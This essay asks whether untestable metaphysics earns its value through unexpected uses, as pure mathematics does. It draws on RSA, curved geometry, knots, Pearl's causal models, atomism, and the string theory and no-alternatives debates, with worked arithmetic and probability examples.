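In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Another medallist, Timothy Gowers, agreed with much of this but declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explains that he thinks many good mathematicians, himself included, care at least as much about solving problems as about conceptual understanding.

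If the signatories are right, Baron can take the comparison further than he did in 2018. The lack of settled answers in metaphysics would then matter less, as long as people who work on its questions come to understand something.

Gowers gives an example of this from mathematics. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them is a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have the differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers have the differences 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time, and this pattern continues for all cubes. He noticed that something similar happens with fourth, fifth and higher powers. He never proved the theorem, but he understood this part of algebra much better when he met it later at school.

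A philosopher who fails to find out whether there is a wall can also learn something, such as the result about moving bricks by a hair's breadth. But what the boy learned about cubes was true whether or not he was right about Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could prove it later without taking a side on anything. The philosopher learns what she would have to accept if she gave the "sometimes" answer, and this will matter to her mainly while she still wonders whether that answer is true.

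## Does untestable philosophy find uses as pure mathematics does?

People can value a subject for its results without caring about its questions. Baron thinks the results of pure mathematics are arguably the most important reason to value it, since scientists and engineers keep finding uses for it. He defends metaphysics in the same way.

### The argument from use

Baron's argument starts with the mathematics that people have already used:

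1. People can use some results of pure mathematics to achieve something outside mathematics.
2. What they achieve is worth having.
3. So some results of pure mathematics are worth having.

The use doesn't have to be scientific. If mathematics helped only artists, the argument would still work for anyone who values art.

Most results of pure mathematics have no use yet, so Baron needs a way to extend the conclusion to them. He argues that we are very bad at predicting which results will turn out to be useful, so it makes sense to pursue many kinds. He also argues that the parts of mathematics depend on one another, so a theorem that nobody ever applies may help to prove one that somebody does. His three main examples of unexpected use are number theory, curved geometry and knots, all taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

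### Number theory and secret messages

Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and he did not expect anyone to do so for many years. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, a way of encrypting messages based on number theory. It became a basis of internet security, and armies use encryption too.

Suppose a shop wants its customers to send it secret numbers. It picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and a public key, 3, and keeps a private key, 7, to itself. A customer who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power of the public key, which gives 4³ = 64. She then divides 64 by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.

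The shop raises 31 to the power of its private key and also keeps only the remainder. There is no need to work out the whole of 31⁷, because we can take remainders along the way:

- 31² = 961 = 29 × 33 + 4, so 31² leaves 4.
- 31⁶ is 31² cubed, so it leaves the same remainder as 4³ = 64, which is 31.
- 31⁷ therefore leaves the same remainder as 31 × 31 = 961, which is 4.

So the shop recovers the customer's number. To see why this always works, we need a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is a prime that does not divide m, then m to the power p − 1 leaves the remainder 1 when we divide it by p. Using both keys in turn raises the message m to the power 3 × 7 = 21, and the proof goes like this:

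1. If 3 does not divide m, then m² leaves 1 on division by 3, and so does m²⁰. So m²¹ leaves the same remainder as m. If 3 does divide m, both remainders are 0.
2. In the same way, m¹⁰ and therefore m²⁰ leave 1 on division by 11, so m²¹ and m leave the same remainder here too.
3. So both 3 and 11 divide the difference between m²¹ and m, and therefore 33 does.
4. Since m is less than 33, the remainder of m²¹ on division by 33 is m itself.

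The private key has to be 7 because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, and 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can therefore work out the private key. In practice the published number has more than 600 digits, and the method is safe only as long as nobody can split such numbers into their prime factors.

Fermat found his theorem while studying perfect numbers, which equal the sum of the smaller numbers that divide them (6 = 1 + 2 + 3). Few subjects seem to have less practical purpose.

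### Curved space and knots

On a flat map, the square of the distance between two points is x² + y², where x is the east-west distance between them and y is the north-south distance. On a globe we need a different formula, because one degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator but only half as much at 60 degrees north. In 1854 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann showed that a formula for the distance between neighbouring points is enough to describe a curved space with any number of dimensions, if the formula can change from place to place.

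In four dimensions the formula needs ten coefficients at each point, one for the square of each coordinate and one for each of the six pairs of coordinates. In 1912 Einstein asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help with a theory of gravity, and Grossmann pointed him to the work of Riemann and his successors. In the finished theory, the ten coefficients describe gravity. Landsman, in *Philosophy of Mathematical Physics*, traces them back through the gravitational potential, a single quantity that Laplace, Poisson and others introduced around 1800 in place of Newton's forces. The theory now has everyday uses, including satellite navigation. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, and if engineers did not correct for this, positioning errors would grow by about ten kilometres a day.

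A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string, and the main question is which loops we can turn into one another without cutting them. The simplest real knot is the trefoil, an overhand knot with its ends joined. We can colour a drawing of it to prove that it never comes undone. We give each unbroken piece of string in the drawing one of three colours, so that the pieces that meet at a crossing are either all the same colour or all different. Whether we can do this using more than one colour does not change however we move the string. The usual drawing of the trefoil has three pieces, which all meet at every crossing, so we can make them red, green and blue. A plain loop is one piece and can have only one colour, so the trefoil can't become a plain loop.

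Baron says mathematicians studied knots for fun until Vaughan Jones and Edward Witten connected the subject with fundamental physics in the 1980s. Biologists also use knot theory to work out what enzymes do when they cut and rejoin tangled DNA.

### How often does this happen?

These cases are famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often pure mathematics fails to find a use. The mathematics was also less pure than it seems, because it was tied to questions about physics. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested in 1867 that atoms were knotted rings in the ether, and his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait began listing knots to classify them. The theory was wrong, but mathematicians continued to study knots. Riemann ended his 1854 lecture by asking what determines the geometry of physical space, and suggested looking for the answer in the forces that act on it.

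*Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this is the general pattern, and that mathematics becomes useful when it grows out of nature. Its main example is set theory. Georg Cantor came to infinite sets through Fourier series, which represent functions as sums of simple waves. Engineers use these series in signal processing and medical imaging. But the paper claims that later set theorists who separated their subject from physics have produced hardly any tools that scientists, engineers or even most pure mathematicians use. One of its examples is the independence of the continuum hypothesis.

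This seems right about the higher parts of set theory, but RSA is a clear exception to the general pattern. Physicists also often find unexpected uses for mathematics. Landsman mentions the physicist Eugene Wigner's example of complex numbers, which include a square root of −1. Sixteenth-century mathematicians introduced them to solve equations, and quantum mechanics uses them throughout. The ancient Greeks studied ellipses some eighteen centuries before Kepler found that planets move in them.

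According to Kellogg Insight, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones tried to measure how often research of any kind finds a use. For a 2017 study in *Science*, they built a network of citations among research papers and patents. Of the papers that other papers had cited at least once, 80% led to a patent through some chain of citations. Jones had not expected the links to be so widespread.

The figure shows that little research is completely isolated, but it is weaker evidence of usefulness than it looks. It leaves out papers that nobody cited, covers all the sciences and not just mathematics, and includes papers linked to a patent only through a chain of other papers, each of which may have cited the one before it for background. Inventors and patent examiners also cite papers partly to mark the legal limits of an invention, so even a direct citation doesn't show that the inventor needed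 the paper.

How often mathematics finds a use matters because being unable to predict which research will be useful isn't enough to justify funding it. Suppose a project costs one unit of money and a useful result is worth a thousand. If one project in a hundred succeeds, we get back about ten units for each one we spend. If one in ten thousand succeeds, we get back a tenth of a unit. We are equally bad at picking the winners in both cases, but only the first is worth funding. So Baron's argument requires that metaphysics find uses often enough, or find important enough ones, as well as find them unpredictably.

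Baron's other reason, that the parts of mathematics depend on one another, is stronger for algebra and geometry than for the theory of infinite sets. He borrows from Colyvan a chain that runs from physics through calculus to that theory. But Solomon Feferman argued that physicists can get nearly all the mathematics they use from axioms that prove nothing more about whole numbers than Peano arithmetic does. If so, the chain stops well short of the largest infinite sets. In algebra and geometry, Gowers warns that trying to remove the useless parts would damage the useful ones.

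### What Pearl took from Lewis

Baron's best example of useful metaphysics is David Lewis's theory of causation. In 1973 Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each of which would not have happened without the one before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed a way of representing causes that also depends on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Researchers now use Pearl's method in epidemiology, psychology, engineering and the study of traffic.

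A model of Pearl's kind is a set of equations, one for each thing that depends on others. A very small one might have two:

1. The barometer reads low exactly when the air pressure is low.
2. There is a storm exactly when the air pressure is low.

If we see a low reading, we can infer a storm is coming. Now suppose the pressure is high and somebody pushes the needle down by hand. To find out what would happen, Pearl tells us to replace line 1 with "the barometer reads low" and leave everything else alone. The pressure is still high, so by line 2 there is no storm. The reading is a good sign of a storm but doesn't cause one. Anyone can check this by pushing a needle, so the model has observational consequences. With a larger model, an epidemiologist can work out what would happen if everyone stopped smoking, even though she can't make them stop.

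Baron says that Pearl's work draws heavily on Lewis's, and Pearl acknowledges it. Pearl took the connection between causes and counterfactuals but, Baron says, not Lewis's exact account. Lewis's theory is metaphysics because it claims that causation is nothing more than a chain of counterfactual dependence, which no observation could test. Pearl's method works whether or not this claim is true, and most philosophers think it is false.

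The connection was not new either. Hume wrote in 1748 that if the cause had not existed, the effect would not have existed. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman defined the effect of a farming method by comparing the harvests a plot would give with and without it, and Donald Rubin extended the idea to medicine and social science in the 1970s. The geneticist Sewall Wright drew diagrams of causes with equations attached in the 1920s. So scientists could probably have developed something like Pearl's models without Lewis, though perhaps later or in a less general form.

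Lewis's contribution still had value. Pearl also used the puzzle cases philosophers had collected, including ones like Suzy and Billy's, to test his own account of when one particular event causes another. Those cases were useful to him because they had caused problems for Lewis's theory.

Baron compares this to Einstein's use of curved geometry. He says that Riemann's geometry was not a theory of spacetime and that Einstein took over only parts of it, as Pearl did with Lewis's theory. But the parts Einstein took were theorems, which he could rely on because mathematicians had proved them. Pearl took an idea from Lewis's theory and had to show for himself that it worked.

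### Parts, persons and phones

Baron also discusses examples that Katherine Hawley collected. Computer scientists build lists of categories and relations, called ontologies, so that programs can reason about the world, and psychiatrists ask which disorders are real kinds and which are only convenient labels. Baron concedes that the scientists in these examples explore the same topics as metaphysicians rather than adopt a particular metaphysical theory.

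One such ontology comes close to the question about the wall. Biologists keep a large database, the Gene Ontology, that records where in a cell the products of each gene are found. Programs that use its relation "is part of" follow the rule that if x is part of y and y is part of z, then x is part of z, which is axiom 2 for parts and wholes. If someone records that a protein is active in the nucleolus, a program can infer that it is active in the nucleus, because the nucleolus is part of the nucleus. The biologists don't need to decide whether any things at all make up a further thing, so they have a use for the axiom that everyone accepts but not for the disputed answers.

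In ethics, by contrast, an untestable claim has found a use. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's continued existence consists only in the right kind of physical and mental continuity, such as memory and character, with no further fact about who someone is. He used this claim to attack egoism and to support utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. If he was wrong about persons, those arguments lose their support. Since we could not learn by observation which theory of persons is right, Parfit's conclusions about ethics are at least as open to doubt as his theory.

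The extended mind thesis falls between these cases. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, just as someone else would recall it. They argued that if the notebook does what memory does, it is part of his mind. By 2018 their paper had almost 4,000 citations. Baron asks us to imagine what we would have lost if someone had shut down metaphysics in 1997.

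A psychologist can learn something by studying Otto and his notebook together. She could test how much he remembers with and without it, or whether long-married couples remember more together than apart. But scientists were already doing this kind of research before Clark and Chalmers wrote about Otto. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of a navy ship work out its position together, using charts and instruments, although no single person does the whole calculation. He did not need to claim that the charts were part of anyone's mind. Clark and Chalmers drew much more attention to such cases, which may be a service, but we can't judge from the number of citations how much of the later research depended on their thesis. Many of the people who cite it are philosophers arguing about whether it is true.

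### Einstein and the philosophers

Baron's example from physics is relationism, the view that space and time are nothing over and above the relations between things and events. Its opponents, substantivalists, think that space and time would exist even if there were nothing in them. Isaac Newton argued against relationism with a bucket of water hanging from a twisted rope:

1. When we let go, the bucket starts to spin, but at first the water does not. The water is moving relative to the bucket, and its surface is flat.
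2. Friction gradually makes the water spin with the bucket. The water is now at rest relative to the bucket, and its surface is hollow.
3. So the surface is not hollow because of motion relative to the bucket.

Newton concluded that the water was spinning relative to space itself. In 1883 the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach replied that it might instead be spinning relative to the stars and the other matter in the universe, and that nobody could say what would happen if the sides of the bucket were several miles thick. Baron points out that the observations available then gave no reason to prefer either view.

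Baron follows Matias Slavov in holding that relationism inspired Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, according to which people moving relative to one another can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time. Einstein acknowledged the influence of Mach's philosophy in a letter to Moritz Schlick, and Baron thinks he was most likely referring to relationism.

John Norton has argued that Einstein learned from Hume and Mach not to trust a concept beyond its basis in experience. People had assumed that it always makes sense to say that two distant events happen at the same time, and Einstein asked how anyone could find out. If Norton is right, the philosophy that helped Einstein was related to the positivists' demand for tests, which critics later used against metaphysics.

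Einstein also hoped to make his general theory, published in 1915, agree with Mach, but he didn't fully succeed. According to the theory, a spinning body can bulge even in an otherwise empty universe. Baron concludes that Einstein ended up applying a substantivalist model, though philosophers still argue about this. If Baron is right, Einstein used both sides of the debate within ten years, and their usefulness to him was no sign of which side was right.

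Part of Mach's question became testable. General relativity implies that a spinning mass drags nearby space around with it very slightly, so a spinning bucket with sides miles thick would have a tiny effect on the water. In 2011 NASA reported that gyroscopes on a satellite, Gravity Probe B, had turned by about the amount the theory predicts for the spinning Earth. Mach's question about the thick bucket was untestable in 1883, but not in principle.

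### Atoms

The most famous philosophical theory to become testable is atomism. In the fifth century BC Leucippus and Democritus taught that everything consists of tiny indivisible bodies moving through empty space. Aristotle reports an argument of this kind:

1. Suppose that we could divide a body at every point.
2. The pieces left over would have no size.
3. No number of pieces without size could make up a body again.
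4. So there must be pieces that we cannot divide.

Mathematicians now reject line 3 because they treat a line as a set of points that each have no length. For more than two thousand years, nobody could check the conclusion by observation.

At the start of the nineteenth century, John Dalton found evidence for atoms in the weights of substances that combine. For example, 12 grams of carbon can combine with 16 grams of oxygen to form carbon monoxide, or with 32 grams to form carbon dioxide. The second amount of oxygen is twice the first, as we would expect if each carbon atom takes either one oxygen atom or two. Many chemists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction.

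In 1905 Einstein worked out how a small particle floating in water should move if water consists of molecules. The molecules would constantly knock against the particle, and because the knocks would not quite balance, it would wander. If water were continuous, there would be no such knocks. He calculated that a particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should wander about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. The distance depends on how many molecules there are in a given amount of matter. A few years later the French physicist Jean Perrin measured the wandering and used it to estimate the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon, which is about 6 × 10²³. Very different methods gave similar numbers, and Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading sceptic, accepted that atoms exist.

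Seventeenth-century scientists read in ancient authors about Democritus's idea that very small bodies combine to make up everything else, and they adopted it. They had to add almost everything that made it testable, such as weights, speeds and numbers. The idea also changed. Physicists soon split the atom, so the particles that Perrin counted were not the indivisible ones that Aristotle's argument was about. Whether matter has smallest parts is still an open question.

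Atomism is a good reason not to abandon a theory just because we can't test it yet, and critics who called atoms meaningless in 1850 would have been mistaken. But Baron is defending theories that are untestable in principle. Democritus could have said what someone with much sharper eyes would see, as Ayer could for the mountains on the far side of the moon. Defenders of "always" and "never" can't name any difference that sharper eyes would find in the garden, because they agree on everything that would be visible. McLeod and Parsons could answer that we are poor judges of what is untestable in principle, as the example of time showed. That is a reason for caution, but it supports every untestable theory equally, including the one about potatoes.

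### Plundering metaphysics

Steven French and Kerry McKenzie, philosophers of physics, propose a more modest use. They think philosophers who interpret physics should draw freely on metaphysicians' work, as a mechanic takes a spanner from a toolbox. They don't expect physicists to read metaphysics. French argues that we can learn from physics that there are particles, but not whether each is an individual object, as a chair is. Until we answer such questions, he says, we don't have a clear picture of what we believe when we believe physics.

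Their main example is structural realism. One version, which James Ladyman defends, implies that the world consists at bottom of structure, meaning relations, and not of objects. Its defenders have to say how the objects that physicists talk about are related to the structure, and French found three possible answers in metaphysicians' work on dependence:

- What makes each object the one it is depends on the relations, and what makes the relations what they are depends on the objects.
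- The identity of the objects depends on the relations, but not the other way round.
- There would be no objects at all if the relations were different.

There is some irony in this, because Ladyman is one of the best-known critics of the metaphysics that French is plundering.

#### Lee's example

Chanwoo Lee, in *What Analytic Metaphysics Can Do For Scientific Metaphysics*, supports the proposal by comparing two arguments, one about quantum particles and one about composition. Suppose two particles of the same type can each be in state 1 or state 2. If they behave like tossed coins, there are four equally likely arrangements: both in 1, both in 2, the first in 1 and the second in 2, and the reverse. The probability that they are in the same state is then 2/4. But for some quantum particles, such as photons, swapping the particles doesn't produce a new arrangement, so there are only three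 equally likely arrangements and the probability is 2/3.

Some philosophers infer that such particles are not individual objects. Others say that they are, but that nature allows only certain combined states. Physics is consistent with both views. In 1998 Ladyman argued that we should avoid the question by giving up the idea that the world is fundamentally made of objects.

In 1995 John O'Leary-Hawthorne and Andrew Cortens had argued similarly about composition. They suggested that "there is a table here" and "there are bits arranged like a table here" are two imperfect ways of stating a single fact, and that "It is tabling here" would state it better, much as we say "It is raining". If they are right, the best description of the garden is "It is walling there", which neither the "always" nor the "never" theorist offers, and there is no further question about how many things there are.

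Lee finds the same pattern in both arguments:

1. Two theories disagree about a question that would not arise if there were no objects.
2. Nobody can settle the question, even in principle.
3. Other things being equal, it is an advantage to get rid of a question that nobody can settle.
4. So we have a reason to stop believing in objects.

The pattern doesn't mention walls or particles. Lee thinks a metaphysician could have worked it out while thinking about tables, and a philosopher of physics could then have applied it to quantum mechanics, much as Einstein applied Riemann's geometry. But he says there is no reason to believe this happened. He also grants that philosophers of physics could easily have worked out the pattern by themselves, whereas physicists could not easily have worked out Riemann's geometry.

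Lee doesn't defend the two arguments, and the pattern holds only "other things being equal". Nobody will ever find out whether the number of dinosaurs that have lived was odd or even, and the question would not arise if there had been no dinosaurs. That is no reason to stop believing in them, because we have fossils. So someone who uses the pattern against objects has to show that we have no similar evidence for them, and the argument then depends mostly on whether we have such evidence.

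One might also object to Lee that mathematicians' theories can't conflict with science because they are not about the world, while metaphysicians' theories are. He answers that mathematicians' theories were once about the world too. People regarded Euclid's geometry as the theory of physical space, and had to treat it as purely abstract only after general relativity. Perhaps metaphysicians' theories could also be treated as purely abstract. But when physicists stopped using Euclid's geometry for the space near the sun, mathematicians kept all his theorems. If we treated the "always" answer as purely abstract, we would keep its consequences but lose the answer to the question about the wall.

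### Arroyo and Arenhart's objections

Raoni Arroyo and Jonas Arenhart have criticised the plundering proposal in several papers. Their *Floating Free from Physics* (2020) uses an interpretation of quantum mechanics on which a measurement has a definite outcome only because a conscious observer intervenes. Anyone who accepts this interpretation has to believe that consciousness exists and affects matter, but the interpretation is compatible with more than one metaphysical theory of what consciousness is. French hopes that adding metaphysics to physics will help us understand the world. Arroyo and Arenhart reply that if we can add several incompatible theories equally well, adding one of them doesn't improve our understanding.

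In their 2026 paper, Arroyo and Arenhart apply the standard textbook tests for analogies to the claim that possible uses in the philosophy of science justify metaphysics as possible uses in science justify pure mathematics. An argument by analogy is weak if the two things compared differ in a way that matters to the conclusion. Arroyo and Arenhart find that this analogy fails because metaphysics and pure mathematics differ in where people apply them and in their grounds for doing so. They add that people who argue this way often take for granted that metaphysics is valuable to science, which is what they were supposed to show.

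In their 2022 paper, Arroyo and Arenhart explain that mathematics and metaphysics are applied in different places. Scientists use mathematics, but they do not look for solutions to their problems in metaphysics books. Philosophers of science are the ones who use theories of dependence or individuality. Someone who wanted to stop funding pure mathematics because it had no use in physics would not change her mind on hearing that pure mathematicians use it to do more pure mathematics. In the same way, Arroyo and Arenhart think, Ladyman and Ross would not be impressed to hear that metaphysics is useful for interpreting science with the help of metaphysics.

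This also explains the charge of taking value for granted. A tool is valuable because of what people do with it. If they use theories of dependence only to decide how structure is related to objects, then the theories are worth having only if that question is worth answering. For example, physics doesn't favour any of French's three answers to it, and a philosopher who had never heard of quantum mechanics could have asked the same question and found the same three.

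RSA shows one way the grounds might differ. Once the shop has turned its customers' messages into numbers, Fermat's theorem guarantees that it will read them correctly, because the theorem is true of all whole numbers. Engineers can rely on the result without deciding what numbers are. A philosopher who applies a theory of dependence to particles has no such guarantee, since other philosophers reject the theory, and if it is false of particles, she may learn nothing about them from it. She can still use the theory to work out what would follow if it were true.

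### Baron's replies

Baron wants examples from science itself, so his argument differs slightly from the one that Arroyo and Arenhart attack. Epidemiologists who use Pearl's models are not doing philosophy, so the objection about where people apply metaphysics does not undermine his main example. It does count against using Parfit, French and Lee to persuade a naturalist.

Baron answers the objection that applied mathematics is far more successful than applied metaphysics, and that this success is what makes pure mathematics valuable. He points to what he calls the massive and stunning influence of Lewis's theory and the extended mind thesis, and to Einstein. He suspects that the history of physics contains other examples, and that we know of so few because hardly anyone has looked.

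The other objection is that science can't do without mathematics but could do without metaphysics. Baron first answers that causal modelling and the extended mind thesis have become indispensable to several sciences. He is right about causal modelling, but the part scientists can't do without is the part Pearl developed and tested. Baron's second answer is better. Even if Hartry Field were right that physicists could manage without numbers, mathematics would still have helped them enormously, so a tool can be valuable without being indispensable. The same applies to Lewis, who may have saved Pearl years of work even if someone else would eventually have had the same idea.

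This answer makes it much easier to show that metaphysics has some value, because almost any influence counts. Lewis's paper on causation is probably useful by the standard of Ahmadpoor and Jones, since Pearl cites it and any patent that cites Pearl would link it to an invention. But chess was useful too, because it gave computer scientists a problem to work on for decades, and hardly anyone would conclude that universities should employ people to study openings. Baron's argument justifies a great deal besides metaphysics if a little usefulness is enough. If the uses must repay the cost of the research, he needs to know how often metaphysicians produce something like Lewis's theory.

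A historian could compare the two fields by taking every article that a metaphysics journal and a pure mathematics journal published in, say, 1973, and reading the scientific papers that cite each article to see what they used from it. The count for each field would then include the articles that found no scientific use.

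## What does the dispute over string theory show about theories without tests?

Atomism went untested for more than two thousand years. String theory is also a theory of what everything consists of, and physicists have worked on it since 1968 without being able to test it directly. Wolchover (2026) describes it in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* as still the most popular candidate for a single mathematical framework for all matter and forces. Most of its defenders mean it as a description of the physical world, so they can't simply compare themselves to pure mathematicians. Some argue instead that we can have good reasons to believe a theory before anyone tests it.

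### Small strings and large machines

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity and everything else with quantum mechanics. When they treat particles as points and try to combine the two theories, their calculations for very short distances give infinite answers. According to string theory, what looks like a point is a strand or loop of energy, and different vibrations of the string appear as different kinds of particle. One vibration has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Because strings are spread out, the infinities disappear from the calculations that physicists know how to do.

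The theory requires ten dimensions. Four are the familiar three of space and one of time. The other six are curled up so tightly that we don't notice them, much as a garden hose looks like a line from far away. The shape of these six determines which particles we find in the other four.

Wolchover gives the size of strings as 10⁻³³ cm. To see smaller details, physicists need particles with more energy, just as a microscope needs light with a shorter wavelength. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, a ring 27 kilometres around, collides protons at an energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts. Seeing strings would take about 900 trillion times as much energy. With magnets of the same strength, the ring would have to grow in proportion, to roughly 2,500 light years around.

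Nobody will build this machine, but we know what physicists would look for with it. At such energies, strings would scatter off one another differently from point particles. So the claim that particles are strings is untestable at present but not in principle, like Ayer's claim about mountains on the far side of the moon. The obstacle is the size of the apparatus, whereas no apparatus of any size would help answer the question about the wall.

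Another obstacle is that the equations seem to allow an enormous number of solutions, each with its own shape for the extra dimensions and its own particles and forces. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and one of the theory's best-known critics, puts the number at perhaps 10⁵⁰⁰. *Data vs theory* quotes him arguing that so many solutions would fit everything we have measured that one could get almost any result for the next measurement. For illustration, suppose that our measurements so far amount to two hundred digits and that the solutions are spread evenly. Each digit rules out nine solutions in ten, which still leaves about 10³⁰⁰.

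Defenders can answer that Newton's laws don't determine how many planets there are either, and that we have to get such facts from observation. But once astronomers had measured the positions and speeds of the planets, they could use Newton's laws to make definite predictions for the following year. String theorists have not yet found a solution that matches our world in every detail and lets them do the same.

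### The protest of 2014

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, published in *Nature* in December 2014, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk protested against physicists who wanted to relax the demand for tests. They appealed to Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and proposed asking a theory's defenders what possible evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If there is none, they argued, the theory isn't scientific.

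Ellis and Silk did not claim that string theory fails this test completely. It relies on supersymmetry, which implies that every known kind of particle has an undetected partner. The Large Hadron Collider could have produced these partners, but physicists had found none. Ellis and Silk complained that defenders could always say the partners were too heavy for the machine to produce. They also compared the theory to a promissory note, because it has many variants and nobody has fully defined it.

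They were harsher about the multiverse, the idea that vast numbers of other universes exist with different values for the constants of nature. The cosmological constant, which governs how the expansion of our universe speeds up, is about 120 factors of ten smaller than quantum theory leads us to expect. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that if it were much larger, matter would have flown apart before galaxies could form. If its value varies from one universe to another, observers will exist only where it is small. Weinberg also argued that in this case our value should not be exactly zero, although many physicists then expected it to be. In 1998 astronomers found that it is small but not zero.

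This success impresses defenders of the multiverse. Ellis and Silk reply that the multiverse could have explained any observation, since every combination of constants occurs somewhere in it, and that other theories can also explain why the cosmological constant isn't huge. Their first objection is too strong if Weinberg's reasoning is sound, because that reasoning would have made a value of exactly zero surprising. But one rough success is still weak evidence for so many universes.

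Whether the multiverse is testable in principle depends on what "in principle" means. If light from other universes can never reach us, the claim that they exist is testable in principle by Ayer's standard but not by Ladyman and Ross's. String theory is testable by both standards, because strings would be in our own universe.

#### Is falsifiability too crude?

Ellis and Silk were answering, among others, the physicist Sean Carroll, who had called falsifiability a "blunt instrument". He suggested instead that a theory should be definite, meaning that it makes a clear claim about how reality works, and empirical, meaning that we judge it by how well it explains the data. A scientific theory may then include things we can't observe if they help to explain things we can, as the other universes might explain the cosmological constant. Carroll returned to the subject in *Beyond Falsifiability: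 Normal Science in a Multiverse* (2018).

The physicist Aurélien Barrau gave a different reply in *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014). He argued that the multiverse is a consequence of theories that we can in principle falsify, rather than a theory itself. General relativity, for example, makes predictions about the inside of a black hole. Nobody could go in and report back, but physicists believe many of these predictions because the theory has passed its tests elsewhere.

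This works for black holes because we have tested general relativity thoroughly. Ellis and Silk object that the multiverse depends on string theory, which nobody has verified, and on speculative ideas about how universes with different physics could arise. Even a well-tested theory would not settle the matter completely, because the evidence would be just as probable if the theory were true only of the part of the universe we can see. To reject that restricted version, we have to call it arbitrary or needlessly complicated, so we rely on simplicity, as Lewis did when he argued for his worlds. But physicists extend a theory that has already made successful predictions, and Lewis had no such theory.

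Ellis and Silk suggested that journals could file speculative work under other headings, such as mathematical rather than physical cosmology. A mathematician might not see this as much of a demotion. Ellis and Silk were defending the meaning of "scientific", and someone could agree with them about string theory and still think people should study it.

### Dawid's three arguments

The other main target of the protest was Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science who had earlier worked as a physicist. In his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* he set out three kinds of argument that, in his view, explain why string theorists trust their theory. The physicist Daniele Oriti states them briefly in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017):

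- **No alternatives.** If nobody has found another theory that explains the same thing, the theory is more likely to be true.
- **Unexpected explanation.** If a theory that people developed to explain one thing turns out to explain another as well, it is more likely to be true.
- **Track record.** If theories that earned trust in these ways within the same research tradition later passed their tests, the new theory is more likely to pass too.

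Dawid explains in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that we already reason this way about theories that have passed many tests. General relativity has agreed with observation so far, but a theory nobody has thought of might fit the same data and predict a different result for the next experiment. When we trust general relativity's next prediction, we assume there is probably no such rival. We assume this partly because physicists have looked hard for rivals without finding any, and partly because general relativity correctly predicted things that physicists had not used to build it.

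Dawid calls this meta-empirical assessment because the evidence is about how the research has gone, not about anything the theory predicts. He thinks such evidence can make an untested theory fairly probable, though not put it on a level with a well-tested one, and that string theory is the best example.

### How a failed search can raise our confidence

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out the first argument using probabilities. They argue that a failed search for rivals is evidence that few exist, and that the fewer rivals a theory has, the more likely it is to be right.

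Here is a toy case with made-up numbers. Suppose that a theory either has no rivals, with probability 0.3, or has many. If it has none, it is right with probability 0.9. If it has many, it is right with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a search for rivals fails with probability 0.9 if there are none to find and 0.5 if there are many. (Even when there are none, physicists may wrongly think that they have found one.)

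1. Before the search, the probability that the theory is right is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.
2. The probability that there are no rivals and the search fails is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
3. The probability that there are many rivals and the search fails anyway is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
4. So after a failed search, the probability that there are no rivals is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.435.
5. The probability that the theory is right is now 0.435 × 0.9 + 0.565 × 0.2, or about 0.50.

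Nobody has tested the theory, but our confidence in it has risen from 0.41 to about 0.50. The mathematics is correct, but a failed search for rival theories supports the theory only if the search is more likely to fail when there are no rivals than when there are many.

Now suppose the search would fail with probability 0.9 whether or not rivals exist, perhaps because the problem is so hard that physicists would overlook most rivals. Line 3 becomes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that there are no rivals stays at 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.3. Our confidence in the theory remains at 0.41.

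| Probability that the search fails if there are many rivals | Confidence in the theory after it fails |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 |

The strength of the no alternatives argument therefore depends on how good physicists are at finding rivals. Ellis and Silk wrote that "We may not have found them yet", and the last row shows what follows if they are right to be so doubtful. Dawid himself reports that decades of intense work have not come close to producing a complete theory of quantum gravity. If it is so hard to finish the theory that most of the field works on, it is not very surprising that nobody has finished a rival. The original proof assumed that the difficulty of a problem is independent of how many solutions it has. Frederik Herzberg showed in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) that the theorem doesn't need this assumption,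 but he also explored the argument's limits.

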